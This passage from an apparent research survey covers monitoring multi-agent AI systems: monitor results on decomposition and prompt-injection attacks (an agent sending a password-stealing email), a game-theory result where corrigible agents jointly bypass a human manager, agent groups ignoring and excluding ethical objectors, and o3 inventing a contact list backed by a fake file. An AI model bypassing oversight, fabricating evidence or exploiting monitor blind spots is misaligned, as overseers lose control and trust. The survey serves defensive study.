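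| What the monitor reads and judges | Decomposition: AUC | Caught | In time | Injection: AUC | Caught | In time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current message; the agent's action | 0.904 | 78% | 33% | 0.921 | 82% | 62% |
| Full history; the agent's action | 0.952 | 94% | 43% | 0.985 | 99.7% | 95% |
| Full history; the intent behind the tasks | 0.960 | 96% | 17% | 0.521 | – | – |

The first two monitors make the fairest comparison because both judge the agent's actions at the same points. With the full history, the share of harmful transcripts missed fell from about 22% to 6% for decomposition attacks and from about 19% to 0.3% for injections.

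But the current-message monitor did far better than you might expect from the argument about the refund ticket. Decomposition attacks in the benchmark often include steps that are harmful by themselves. In one transcript, the agent drafts an email to trick a company's employees into revealing their passwords, which a monitor can flag without seeing the whole plan. The agent commits to sending the email at message 25 and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68.

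The third monitor shows that seeing the full history can be useless if a monitor checks for the wrong thing. It did little better than chance on injections, while the current-message monitor reached 0.921. In the benign transcripts, the agent received the same malicious instructions but refused them. A monitor that reacts to the instructions cannot tell these cases from the ones where the agent obeyed. Even at its strictest usable setting, the third monitor flagged 63% of the benign transcripts.

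The third monitor also caught almost every decomposition attack, but it usually raised its first alarm before the agent had done anything harmful. This was partly because it judged the user's messages as well as the agent's, so it often flagged a request just before the agent acted on it. Early alarms would cause a similar problem when monitoring for coordination failures. An alarm the first time billing returns a ticket would interrupt many exchanges that were about to succeed.

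Checking more than one message at a time also takes more compute. If a monitor rereads the whole history after every message, its token use grows as steeply as that of the agents in a loop.

These results do not measure how well either kind of monitor detects coordination failures. The benchmark contains no livelocks or circular disputes, and each transcript has one central agent. It also tests deliberate misuse, where somebody wants a harmful result and the agent usually has to do something harmful to produce it. The refund ticket contains no harmful act comparable to the email that steals passwords. The current-message monitor will therefore probably also do well on late steps in an escalation, but not on loops of ordinary messages. All the transcripts are also partly synthetic, because a Gemma model wrote the agents' replies and simulated most of the tools' results.

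### When safe agents form an unsafe group

Testing agents one at a time has a weakness similar to checking messages one at a time, because an agent may behave differently when others are present. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows this mathematically for corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people approve or stop its actions.

In their model, an agent can act, ask a person for approval, or switch itself off. Asking is useful because the person knows whether the action would be good, though the person sometimes makes mistakes. If the agent expects the action to be worth μ, with variance σ², it prefers to ask when

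|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

where β measures how erratic the person's decisions are. An agent that is more uncertain has more to gain from asking, and an agent that expects the person to choose badly has less.

In one example, two agents each control an advertising campaign under the same marketing manager. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other to lose 0.48, with a variance of 1 for both, and β is also 1. If both campaigns run, the first gets 40% of the budget and the second gets 60%. The table gives the result each agent expects, with the first agent's figure first.

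| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 asks | Agent 2 scraps its campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 asks** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 scraps its campaign** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If the other agent scraps its campaign, each agent prefers to ask, because it expects 0.49 from asking and 0.48 from launching. Each would therefore pass a corrigibility test if tested alone. But if both plan to ask, agent 1 can raise its expected result from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching. Agent 2 then does better by launching too, with an expected result of 0.10 instead of 0.03, and agent 1 has no reason to switch back. Both agents bypass the manager and expect a worse result than if both had asked.

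Asking is risky for each agent because the manager might approve only the other campaign. Sharing the budget also gives the agents less reason to ask. If agent 1 knows that agent 2 will launch, its own launch changes the result by 0.4 times the difference between the two campaigns' earnings. The expected change is 0.384, with a variance of 0.32, so the limit for asking is only 0.16.

Corrigible agents form a corrigible group if the values of their actions add up, because each agent's contribution is then the same whatever the others do. But a small bonus for acting together can break this result. If an agent expects its action to be worth 0.4, and there is a bonus of 0.15 when a second agent also acts, then the first agent's contribution is worth 0.55 when the second acts. That is above the limit of 0.5, so the first agent stops asking.

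The model assumes that agents choose at the same time and cannot communicate. In an example from an earlier version of the paper, two nations' agents face a cyber crisis. Each gets 6 if both wait for approval and 3 if both act, and neither gains by acting if it expects the other to wait, so communication might be enough to get both to wait. In the advertising example, agent 1 would still gain by breaking a promise to ask, so the agents would need a binding agreement. The theorem shows that separate tests cannot guarantee a corrigible group, but it does not show how often language models behave this way.

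In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) simulate 15 risks that arise in groups and conclude that safeguards on individual agents are not enough to prevent them. In the clearest case, five agents planned a patient's treatment in sequence. The second recommended the plan that medical guidelines support, and the third, whose instructions gave it the biases of a flawed senior clinician, recommended a worse one. The last two agents, which checked the plan and wrote the final version, chose the right plan in all ten runs. When their instructions also described the third agent as highly experienced, they chose the wrong plan in all ten, even though the instructions warned that authorities can be mistaken.

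Ten runs per condition are enough to establish so large a difference in this one setup. A check on single messages could easily pass the wrong plan if it had no access to the patient's record. But the result only weakly supports the broader conclusion about safeguards, because removing the description from two agents' instructions prevented every error.

In another test, GPT-4o always asked for clarification when it received an ambiguous request directly. As the first agent in a travel or trading pipeline, it never asked, across three runs of each of four scenarios. The presence of other agents may explain the change, but the pipeline also gave the model a specific role, such as turning requests into orders, and that role might have had the same effect without any other agents.

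Mediation also seemed to help groups reach agreement. In each group, three agents with incompatible customs had to plan a festival while a fourth summarized their positions and scored their progress. One of three groups reached the score that counted as agreement, compared with all three when the fourth agent also proposed compromises. But that agent was then scoring the results of its own mediation, so the real improvement may be smaller than the difference in scores.

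*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence because it compares groups with single agents running on the same model. In ten of the tasks, agents wrote a business proposal for a situation based on a real US enforcement action. One task, for example, was to raise a regional bank's profits, which a real lender had done through discriminatory loans. In the other two tasks, agents wrote software that recommends news articles or decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. With Claude Opus 4.1, groups did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics. The ethics scores measured how well proposals followed Anthropic's published principles, how few false articles the news software recommended, and how few sepsis cases the medical software missed.

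The next table shows how far groups scored below single agents on ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Business proposals | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |

The newer model nearly closed the gap in two of the three settings. In the third, news recommendations, single agents and groups improved by the same amount, so the gap stayed the same. Better individual behavior can therefore carry over to groups, but not reliably. The two GPT models tested showed no general gap. One scored low on ethics with or without a group, and the other had trouble sending emails in the right format.

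Single agents refused to write proposals more often, which earned them high ethics scores, but this explains only about 22% of the gap on proposals. Human raters who did not know which system had written a proposal also gave single agents higher average scores (0.72) than groups (0.38). The raters were crowdworkers rather than specialists, and their ratings agreed only moderately with the automatic ones.

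The transcripts suggest two reasons for the gap. Agents with narrow jobs, such as preparing financial projections, often did not consider ethics, whereas a single agent saw the whole problem. Agents also failed to correct each other. When some agents raised ethical concerns by email, others ignored the concerns and later left those agents out of the discussion. In one software run, an agent had written a fairly balanced way to rank news but approved a colleague's plan that maximized misinformation.

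A check on each message would probably have passed many of the emails, since leaving a colleague off the recipient list does not make an email look harmful. But the graders and human raters scored the finished proposals without reading the emails, so a check on the final document could have caught many of these failures, even though they arose from how the agents worked together.

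## Detecting failures from the whole interaction

A monitor that reads the joint trace still needs a rule for recognizing trouble in it. The simplest rule for loops is to look for something that has happened before. In the version that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes, the software turns each tool call and its arguments into a short code, or hash, which is always the same for the same call. It reports a loop if two of these codes match within W steps of each other:

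hash(aᵢ) = hash(aⱼ) for some i < j with j − i ≤ W

Taken literally, this rule raises an alarm whenever an agent opens the same file twice within the window. The guide also gives a more tolerant version, which raises an alarm only once the same call has appeared k times.

Exact matching suits tool calls because they have a fixed format. It works badly on messages because an agent can hand back the refund ticket forty times, worded differently each time. According to *The cognitive companion* (2026), popular frameworks rely on fixed rules. LangGraph limits the number of steps, to 25 by default. AutoGen can stop on a message count, a token budget or a simple text pattern, and OpenHands checks for five set patterns of stagnation. None of these rules detects a loop from what the messages mean.

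### Comparing the state of the work

A monitor can avoid the wording problem by comparing the state of the work instead of the text. For the refund ticket, it could record three facts after every turn.

| Turn | Ticket is with | Duplicate account | Refunded | Same state before? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Billing | Open | $0 | No |
| 2 | Support | Open | $0 | No |
| 3 | Billing | Open | $0 | Yes, at turn 1 |
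| 4 | Support | Open | $0 | Yes, at turn 2 |
| 5 | Billing | Open | $0 | Yes, at turns 1 and 3 |

In a cycle of L turns, the first state appears for the kth time at turn (k − 1)L + 1. Here L is 2, so an alarm on the third appearance comes at turn 5. An alarm on the second would come at turn 3, but would also interrupt tickets that go back and forth twice before support resolves them. A rule that checks only for an unchanged state would miss this loop, because the ticket changes hands every turn.

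The same method can find a circular dispute if the monitor records the group's current choice. In the refund dispute, the group returns to its first choice after three votes, whatever arguments the agents give.

Deciding which facts to record is hard. If they include a timestamp or a turn count, no state ever repeats. If they leave out something important, the method reports progress as a standstill, as the stall detector did when it compared only the names of failed checks. The method also misses the two agents that kept halving each other's numbers, because their values never recurred. Some repetition is harmless, such as when an agent checks every hour whether a parcel has arrived and finds the same state until it does. The record should also show who prompted each message, or the monitor may repeat the mistake of the owner who took Flux offline.

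### Finding a circle of waiting agents

Deadlocked agents may produce no output to compare, so a monitor has to track which agents are waiting for which others. In a waits-for graph, an arrow from one agent to another means the first is waiting for the second. A circle of arrows is a deadlock if each agent in it needs what it is waiting for.

*SyncPlan* (2026), a system for coordinating language-model agents, searches this graph for cycles at every time step and makes a new plan when it finds one. The graph is reliable because waiting is an explicit step in each agent's plan, and one module carries out all the plans. An agent that only writes that it will wait for billing to reply leaves no explicit record of the wait.

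When agents run on separate machines, a monitor may also learn their states at different times and detect a deadlock that never existed. Suppose it checks billing while billing is waiting for support to close the duplicate account. Support then closes the account, sends billing a message saying so, and starts waiting for billing to confirm the payment. If the monitor checks support now, each agent appears to be waiting for the other, although billing can continue as soon as support's message arrives.

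K. Mani Chandy and Leslie Lamport solved this problem in *Distributed Snapshots* (1985). Their method works as follows, with the software around each agent doing the recording:

1. One agent's software records that agent's state and immediately sends a special message, called a marker, to every agent it can write to.
2. When another agent's software receives its first marker, it records its own agent's state and sends out markers in the same way.
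3. After recording its agent's state, the software also records the ordinary messages that arrive from each sender until that sender's marker arrives. These messages were in transit.

In the example, billing's software records that billing is waiting and sends a marker to support. Support's message about the closed account reaches billing before support's marker does, so the snapshot includes the message. The snapshot therefore shows that billing is about to continue, and the monitor raises no alarm.

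The method requires messages to arrive reliably and in the order sent. The snapshot is then consistent, even if the system was never in exactly that state. Any deadlock that existed when the snapshot began will appear in it, so the delay in detecting it depends mainly on how often the monitor takes snapshots. Each snapshot requires one marker for every direction of communication, or 20 for five agents that can all write to each other.

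A deadlock in the snapshot is also real, as long as waiting agents never give up. Language-model agents sometimes do give up, as the philosophers in DPBench could by releasing a fork, so the deadlock may be over by the time somebody acts on the alarm. An agent waiting for a person who never answers isn't part of a circle of waiting agents, so only a time limit will catch it.

### Adding up small increases

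Escalation calls for a different test, because an escalating exchange may never return to an earlier state, and each message may be only slightly harsher than the last. E. S. Page's cumulative-sum test, published in 1954 for industrial inspection, adds up small deviations until they amount to something. Suppose a model scores each message for hostility, and healthy messages score about 2. The monitor keeps a running total S:

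S = max(0, previous S + score − 2.5)

It raises an alarm when S reaches 3. The allowance of 2.5 makes S fall during calm stretches, and the minimum of zero keeps a long calm period from offsetting a later conflict.

| Message | Score | Change | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | +0.5 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 4 | +1.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 5 | +2.5 | 5.0 (alarm) |

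A check that flags single messages scoring 6 or more misses this exchange. Lowering the threshold to 5 would catch the sixth message too, but would also flag one sharp remark in an otherwise calm conversation. If that conversation scored 2, 2, 5, 2 and 2, the cumulative sum would peak at 2.5 and fall again without raising an alarm.

The delay depends on how far the scores rise. If they settle at an average of m, the alarm comes after about 3 / (m − 2.5) messages, or six messages if the average is 3 and two if it is 4. If the average stays at 2.4, the total may never reach the alarm level.

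The false-alarm rate depends on how much healthy scores vary. Suppose each healthy message independently scores 2 or 3. The table gives the average number of healthy messages before a false alarm.

| Healthy messages that score 3 | Alarm at 3 | Alarm at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9,090 | 2.3 million |
| 30% | 687 | 21,000 |
| 50% | 42 | 110 |

Raising the alarm level from 3 to 5 makes false alarms much rarer, but if every message starts to score 3, the alarm takes ten messages to go off instead of six. A developer therefore needs a good sample of healthy exchanges to choose the level sensibly.

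The score also has to fit the type of failure. The inventory agent that split its purchases into orders of $9,999 was escalating a conflict, but a test for hostile language would have given those orders a low score. For the booksellers' programs, the daily percentage rise in price would be a better score. With an allowance of 5 percentage points and an alarm threshold of 60, daily rises of almost 27% would have triggered the alarm on the third day.

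### Labels from a language model

Many failures are hard to reduce to a state or a score, but a language model can look for them if it is given a written description of each. For most of their traces, Cemri and colleagues had a language model read each trace and mark which of the 14 MAST failure modes it contained. Compared with expert labels, the model had an accuracy of 94% and a kappa of 0.77. Experts agreed with 83% of the failures it marked (precision), and it found 77% of the failures the experts had marked (recall).

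The accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because these figures imply that a given mode was present in only about 15% of the judgments. An annotator that never reported a failure would have been right about 85% of the time. The figures also imply a false alarm in about 3% of the cases where a mode was absent, which across 14 modes is roughly one false label for every three traces.

*Ask Your Advisor* (2026) later gave similar results on a small sample. A model's choice of the main MAST failure matched a manual check in 87.5% of 40 runs, which is compatible with a true rate from 74% to 95%. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that models can disagree about why a run failed even when they receive identical inputs. A model may also count a failed run as a success because the right answer appears somewhere in the trace.

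Developers can ask the working agents to watch each other instead, but false alarms then disrupt the work. *Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (2026) compared mild monitoring instructions with stronger ones, which told agents to name the teammate causing a problem and issue a correction. The stronger instructions helped against one kind of disruptive teammate but made teams without disruptive members perform worse. Agents in those teams seem to have mistaken ordinary variation in teamwork for a fault.

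### Warnings one round ahead

Pitre and colleagues tested whether a monitor can predict a failed discussion before it goes wrong. They took 304 debates, paired so that two debates on the same question ended with different answers, one right and one wrong. A language model marked when certain errors began in the debates. The researchers then trained a statistical model to predict, after each round, whether an error would begin in the next. This model didn't use the text of the debates, only 40 measurements of how the agents' answers and stated confidence had changed, such as the size of the majority and the number of agents that had switched sides.

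In the table, a warning counts as correct only if it came before the error. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the study's precision, recall and counts.

| Error | Caught in advance | Precision | False alarms in debates without the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature consensus | 69% | 60% | 36% |
| Disagreement that agents never resolve on its merits | 70% | 52% | 53% |
| Failure to recover after an agent answers "unknown" | 74% | 88% | 4% |

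These figures don't support the "very high recall" claimed in the study's introduction. Warning whenever agents disagree does catch 97% of premature consensus, but it also gives a false alarm in about 93% of debates without premature consensus. GPT-4.1-mini, which read all the messages, caught only 46% and gave false alarms in about 43%. Access to the whole discussion therefore isn't enough if the monitor can't pick out the relevant changes.

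The third error is easier to predict because it has a visible first sign. A rule that warns whenever an agent abstains catches 92% of these cases, with 74% precision.

Even a perfect warning would do little to predict whether the final answer was right, because all three errors were about as common in debates that ended right as in those that ended wrong. The labels are also uncertain. When a model labeled the debates for premature consensus twice, the two runs agreed on 81% of them.

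### Alarms during a run

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, August 2026) applied the cumulative-sum test to many kinds of failure at once. After each step, the monitor records three kinds of data: a numerical summary of the text, the model's uncertainty about its words, and details of the action, such as the tool and any error. A small network trained only on healthy runs predicts the next step, and the monitor measures how far off the prediction was. It adds up these prediction errors separately for each kind of data and raises an alarm if the highest total exceeds a threshold. Dubey set the threshold so that about 5% of healthy validation runs would exceed it.

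Detection varied widely across nine collections of runs with real tools.

| Failure | Share of failed runs detected |
|---|---|
| Looping | 48–100% |
| Tool errors that lead to more errors | 17–100% |
| Drift to a different goal | 66–86% in four of five collections |
| Malformed data | 5–50% |
| Wrong document | 0–20% |

The monitor responds to changes in behavior, so it detects loops well but misses an agent that works normally with the wrong document. It can also miss a goal that changes slowly.

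The alarm level does not carry over between models. When Dubey calibrated the monitor on runs by one small open-weight model and used it on another, it raised an alarm in 75% of healthy runs and ranked failed runs above healthy ones barely better than chance (AUC 0.527). Calibrating it on the second model raised the AUC to 0.885. A company would therefore have to recalibrate the monitor whenever it replaced a model, and perhaps after smaller changes.

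Most of these episodes seem to involve one agent, and Dubey injected many of the failures deliberately. AFTraj-2K, a collection of multi-agent runs from another project, is a harder test. The monitor's AUC there was 0.745, but at the 5% alarm level it caught only 4.8% of the 771 failed runs, about as many as random alarms would catch. This is largely because the monitor needs several steps to accumulate evidence, and 61% of the failed runs ended within three steps of the first error. It caught 51% of those that continued for at least nine steps, but only 53 runs lasted that long.

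Simple checks on the results did better where they applied. In one test, Dubey's monitor caught 54% of failures and raised false alarms in 11 of 63 healthy runs. A program that checked the agent's stated total by recalculating it from the tools' results caught 60%, with no false alarms. Adding a check that the agent had made every required tool call raised this to 96%. On 120 new runs, the two checks together caught 93%, again with no false alarms. A similar check could compare all the payments for a charge with the charge itself. It would catch the customer's double refund if it could read both agents' actions.

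Dubey also tested a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as a judge. It detected 55% of failures, with false alarms in 5% of healthy cases. It caught all 21 cases of goal drift but only 18% of cases with corrupted content, which the monitor detected well in the same collection. Combining detectors can therefore help even if neither is very accurate overall.

### Which agent and which step

An alarm does not identify the cause. Failure attribution tries to determine which agent caused a failure, and at which step. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, use a common definition. A step is a decisive error if replacing it with a correct action, and then running the agents again from that point, would turn failure into success. The root cause is the earliest such step:

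t* = min{t : correcting step t makes the run succeed}

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the task of identifying which agent and step caused a failure, along with Who&When, a benchmark of 184 annotated failures. Dubey reports that the paper's automated methods identified the right agent in up to 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%.

Jin and colleagues report some of the best results since then. They run the trace through a language model, take the model's internal activations at each step, and train a smaller network to rank the steps by how likely each is to be the root cause. The table gives the share of failures in which the top-ranked step was correct.

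| Test set | Random guess | GPT-5.6 Luna, reading step by step | ReCast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, algorithm-generated teams | 16% | 32% | 45% |
| Who&When, handcrafted teams | 6% | 19% | 33% |
| TraceElephant, Captain-Agent | 13% | 29% | 36% |
| TraceElephant, Magentic-One | 6% | 16% | 27% |
| AFTraj-2K | 11% | 54% | 84% |
| Who&When Pro | 26% | 64% | 91% |

The last two results are much higher partly because ReCast trained on other runs from the same collections. In Who&When Pro, a random guess is also right 26% of the time, so its runs must offer few steps to choose from. Many of its errors are artificial, and *BLADE* (2026) removes information from the benchmark that reveals where its creators inserted them. The first four rows are better evidence of how ReCast would do on unfamiliar systems, and in those rows it is wrong more often than right. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure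 Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also reports the best step accuracy on Who&When among the methods it compares, but ReCast's comparison does not include its method.

Locating a failure approximately can still save a developer time. *DeFA* (2026) tested step-by-step prompting with three models on the Who&When failures. The models identified the exact step in 22% to 27% of the failures, but came within three steps in about 60%. ReCast's five highest-ranked steps included the root cause in 78% of the Captain-Agent failures.

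The human labels may place the failure too late. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 multi-agent failures with AI-assisted annotation and found that faults often entered before the step that people had marked as decisive. In a third of the runs, the system detected a problem, but the response never removed the faulty state.

### Why there may be no single culprit

The definition of a root cause can also give odd results when a failure comes from an interaction. When billing refunds $40 and support credits the same $40, canceling either payment would leave the customer with the right amount. Both payments therefore count as decisive errors, and the definition identifies the first as the root cause, even though that payment was correct when the agent made it. In the refund loop, either agent could have resolved the ticket, and the definition identifies support as the root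 cause only because support acted first.

Other failures have no decisive error. If two agents each make a mistake that would ruin the result on its own, the run still fails after either one is corrected. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends giving a set of plausible causes with reasons, because there may be several valid ways to complete a task and several reasonable views of where a run went wrong.

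Blame can also be a matter of degree. In January 2026, Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, divided it with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing a joint result among players. Here the players are single actions, and the result is the risk of an event such as a market crash. If v(S) is the risk when only the actions in S take place, and n is the total number of actions, the share of action a is

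φ(a) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {a}) − v(S)]

where the sum covers every set S that does not contain a. In other words, one adds the actions in every possible order and takes the average increase in risk when a joins.

For the double payment, v can be the amount overpaid. Neither the refund nor the credit alone overpays the customer, but together they overpay her by $40. Whichever payment comes second in the order adds the $40, so each payment's share, averaged over both orders, is $20. The shares add up to the whole loss and don't depend on which agent acted first.

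An exact calculation requires a result for every possible set of actions. One of the paper's simulations, an economy with 10 agents, lasted about 34 steps on average, which gives about 340 actions and more than 10¹⁰⁰ possible sets. Tang and colleagues therefore sampled 1,000 orderings of the actions, which still takes roughly 340,000 modified runs. In small cases with four agents and five steps, the sampled estimates came very close to the exact values.

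To test the shares, the researchers replaced the ten highest-scoring actions with safe ones and measured how far the risk fell. In a simulated stock market with GPT-4o mini, it fell by 60%, compared with 22% for the best competing method and 1% for randomly chosen actions. The Shapley method did best in 24 of 30 comparisons across three kinds of simulation and five models. But in the economy run by Qwen-Plus, replacing the top three actions raised the risk by 32%. The test also somewhat favors the Shapley method, because the test removes actions the same way the method's calculation does.

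That calculation has a more basic limitation for conflicts between agents, because when it removes one agent's action, it replays the other agents' actions unchanged. If one agent locks another out and the other retaliates, removing the lockout leaves the retaliation in place, even though the second agent would probably never have retaliated without the lockout. A Shapley share also measures contribution rather than fault, so the $20 shares do not establish which agent should have paid, and they assign nothing to the developer who let both agents pay.

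### What a joint view costs

The amount of computation monitoring needs depends mostly on whether a language model has to read the record. Dubey's monitor takes less than a thousandth of a second per step, and a cumulative sum requires storing only one number for each score it tracks. A model that rereads a long exchange after every message reads about as much as the agents do. In a 200-message exchange, rereading only after every tenth message cuts the amount read by almost 90% but can delay an alarm by up to nine messages. Methods that avoid generating text can also save time. In *StepFinder*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) report attribution in 79% less time than the fastest method based on a language model.

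Models are also more likely to make mistakes when they read long records. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* found that models located the faulty step better when they read a trace piece by piece, because they had trouble finding details in a long text. But they identified the responsible agent better when they read the whole trace at once, because this task required comparing several agents' behavior.

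Attributing failures more accurately often requires a fuller record, which makes privacy harder to protect. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) found that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the Who&When failures from logs that contained only the agents' outputs. Its benchmark, TraceElephant, adds the inputs and context that each agent received, and *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) cites gains of up to 76.5% from these full traces. The added inputs may include customer records or confidential instructions.

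A joint trace is even harder to obtain when the agents belong to different organizations. *BRIDGE* (2026) repairs faulty handoffs by tracking how agents depend on each other's work, but it needs visible traces and works less well for agents with hidden internal steps. A snapshot is incomplete if one company's software does not pass on the markers. If the companies' clocks disagree, merging their traces by time can place a reply before the message it answers.

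Some detectors need much less than the full text. Two companies could find a circle of waiting agents by sharing only who is waiting for whom, and a livelock by sharing a ticket's number, status and current owner. They could share a hash of the status instead, but if there are only a few possible statuses, anyone can reverse a simple hash by trying them all. None of these reduced records would help much in finding the cause.

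### Failures that still need direct tests

Some of the best detection rates come from settings unlike the refund ticket. Dubey's looping runs appear to involve single agents, so the detection rates of 48% to 100% may not hold for a loop between two agents that each behave normally. Pitre and colleagues tested warnings of premature agreement directly, but their published prediction results do not include oscillating consensus, the label closest to a circular dispute.

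Neither study tested a detector on deadlock, escalation or crowding. Searching for circles detects deadlock exactly if the graph is right, so the main uncertainty is how often agents wait without the software recording it. Testing an escalation detector would require scores from many healthy exchanges as well as hostile ones, because the healthy scores determine the false-alarm rate. A crowding detector could count requests from all agents together, but it would need similar data on normal demand.

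Dubey's recalculated totals come closest to a test for compounding tool actions, but they check the work of one run, not payments by separate agents. Lost information may be the hardest failure to detect, because the monitor has to notice that a message is missing and know who needed it. MAST has a label for withheld information, but its annotator's overall scores do not show how well the annotator recognizes that failure.

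## Stopping and preventing the failures

Developers have to match the remedy to the cause of a coordination failure, because what fixes one may do nothing for another. If support and billing keep returning the refund ticket to each other, a limit on turns will end the exchange. But the limit never takes effect if both agents are silently waiting.

| Failure | Remedy | How it helps |
|---|---|---|
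| Livelock | A limit on the whole task | The exchange ends whatever the models write |
| Deadlock | A fixed order for taking resources or acting | Waiting agents cannot form a circle |
| Circular dispute | A named decision-maker | A settled question stays settled |
| Escalation over conflicting orders | A pause and a ruling by a person | The orders no longer contradict each other |
| Cascade | Structured handoffs and a final check against the original request | Missing and altered facts are easier to find |
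| Crowding | A quota for each agent | Asking more often brings no advantage |
| Compounding tool actions | A delay before actions take effect | Somebody can compare and cancel them |

### Limits on the whole task

*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a catalogue of 63 incidents in working systems, including runaway loops, exhausted budgets and unlimited retries. A limit prevents these only if it covers everything the agents do for a task. Hou and colleagues showed that a limit on an inner call does not stop an outer cycle, and delegation can leave even more of the work outside the limit.

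Suppose each agent may take 20 turns and start three sub-agents, down to three levels below the first agent. That allows 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 agents, which can take 800 turns without any of them exceeding its limit. A shared budget of 100 turns caps the total at 100, however many agents join. The software should attach this budget to the customer's original request, so that opening a new ticket does not restart the count.

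Retries multiply in a similar way. If three nested layers of software each attempt a failed step up to four times, the step can run 4³ = 64 times. A retry can also restart a loop that a limit has just stopped. If a limit ends the refund exchange after 20 turns, and another program treats this as an error and restarts the ticket up to five times, the agents can take 120 turns. Programs that retry failed work therefore have to treat a stop by a limit as final.

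A turn limit doesn't cap spending, because a single turn can call an expensive tool. A time limit doesn't either, because a fast loop can spend a lot in a few minutes. A spending limit may never stop agents that are waiting for each other, because they may spend nothing. Most systems therefore need separate limits on turns, time and spending.

Any of these limits can cut off useful work. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 tickets are stuck and healthy tickets close at the earlier rate of 10% per turn. The table shows what happens if a person spends five minutes on each ticket that reaches the limit.

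| Limit | Healthy tickets stopped | Stuck tickets stopped | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 turns | 120 | 10 | 11 hours |
| 50 turns | 5 | 10 | 1 hour 15 minutes |

With the lower limit, 92% of the stopped tickets would have closed without help. Stopping too early is also a common failure. In MAST, Cemri and colleagues attribute 6.2% of failures to premature termination, about half the share they attribute to agents not recognizing when to stop.

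Passing a ticket to a person with its full record preserves the work done so far only if that person has time to read the record. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) recommends setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. If the agents produce more work than that limit allows, the company should slow them down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. The report also suggests planting known errors to test whether reviewers catch them.

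### Order, authority and a pause

If billing waits for support to close the duplicate account while support waits for billing to pay, the company can break the deadlock with a rule that billing pays first. A rule about which fork to take first eliminated deadlock in all 20 of DPBench's test episodes. But the rule has to cover everything an agent might wait for. If the company later adds a compliance agent that approves refunds only after support has closed the account, the agents will deadlock again.

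A circular dispute needs someone with the final say, though that decision-maker can end the discussion without knowing the right answer. Cemri and colleagues tested this in ChatDev, a framework whose agents play roles in a software company. Giving one role the final say raised the success rate on a set of programming tasks from 25.0% to 34.4%, so about two-thirds of the tasks still failed.

If the decision is another message in the transcript, the other agents can reply to it, and the decision-maker becomes part of the loop. The chief executive agent in Anthropic's shop was supposed to supervise Claudius but joined in its all-night farewells. To prevent this, the software can record the decision in the ticket and reopen it only if an agent supplies new evidence.

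Giving one agent the final say is not enough when the orders come from different people. In Anthropic's experiment with the shared backend, any agent that chose the programming language would have overruled two users. A better procedure is for the software to suspend every agent's permission to change the server, show the conflicting orders to a person with authority over all of them, and update the orders to match that person's decision. If the orders still conflict, the agents may resume the conflict as soon as they regain access.

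A pause can also leave existing damage in place. If the agents have already shut down each other's services, the person may have to restore one before deciding which to keep. Anthropic's experiment did not include an enforced pause, so it does not show how much damage a pause would prevent.

### Forms for handoffs and a check at the end

In a structured handoff, the sender fills in fixed fields instead of writing free text, and software checks them before the next agent starts work. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot to arrange a trip to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot sends the booking agent an accurate summary that leaves out the departure airport and the class of travel. The booking agent assumes the traveler is an executive leaving from the head office and books a business-class flight from the wrong airport. With a form, both fields would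 be empty, and the booking agent would ask for the details before paying.

A form catches missing facts more easily than wrong ones. If support reports the $40 charge as $400, the amount field still contains a valid number. A safer form would hold a reference to the charge, and the payment tool would look up the amount. The form also needs a free-text field, because its designer may not have foreseen facts such as the duplicate account.

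Even if every handoff is complete, the result may not be what the customer asked for, so the final check has to start from her original message and the record of the charge. In the earlier example, the auditing agent instead compared the summary, the refund and the ledger, which all contained the same mistake.

Cemri and colleagues raised ChatDev's success rate from 25.0% to 40.6% by adding a check against the overall task. This was a larger gain than they got from giving a role the final say, but most tasks remained unsolved, and the repairs did not help consistently. Newer models would probably solve more of these tasks with or without the repairs, so their gains may differ in size.

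A model that performs the final check may share the other agents' blind spots. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 models, which found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If each question had three wrong options, they would match 33% of the time by chance. So using a different model for the check helps less than it might seem, and comparing directly with the payment record is more reliable.

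Shared files need a record of where their contents came from. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies work together. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts while the agents were organizing an event. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file whose name suggested it was an export of the list. The other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them there was no list.

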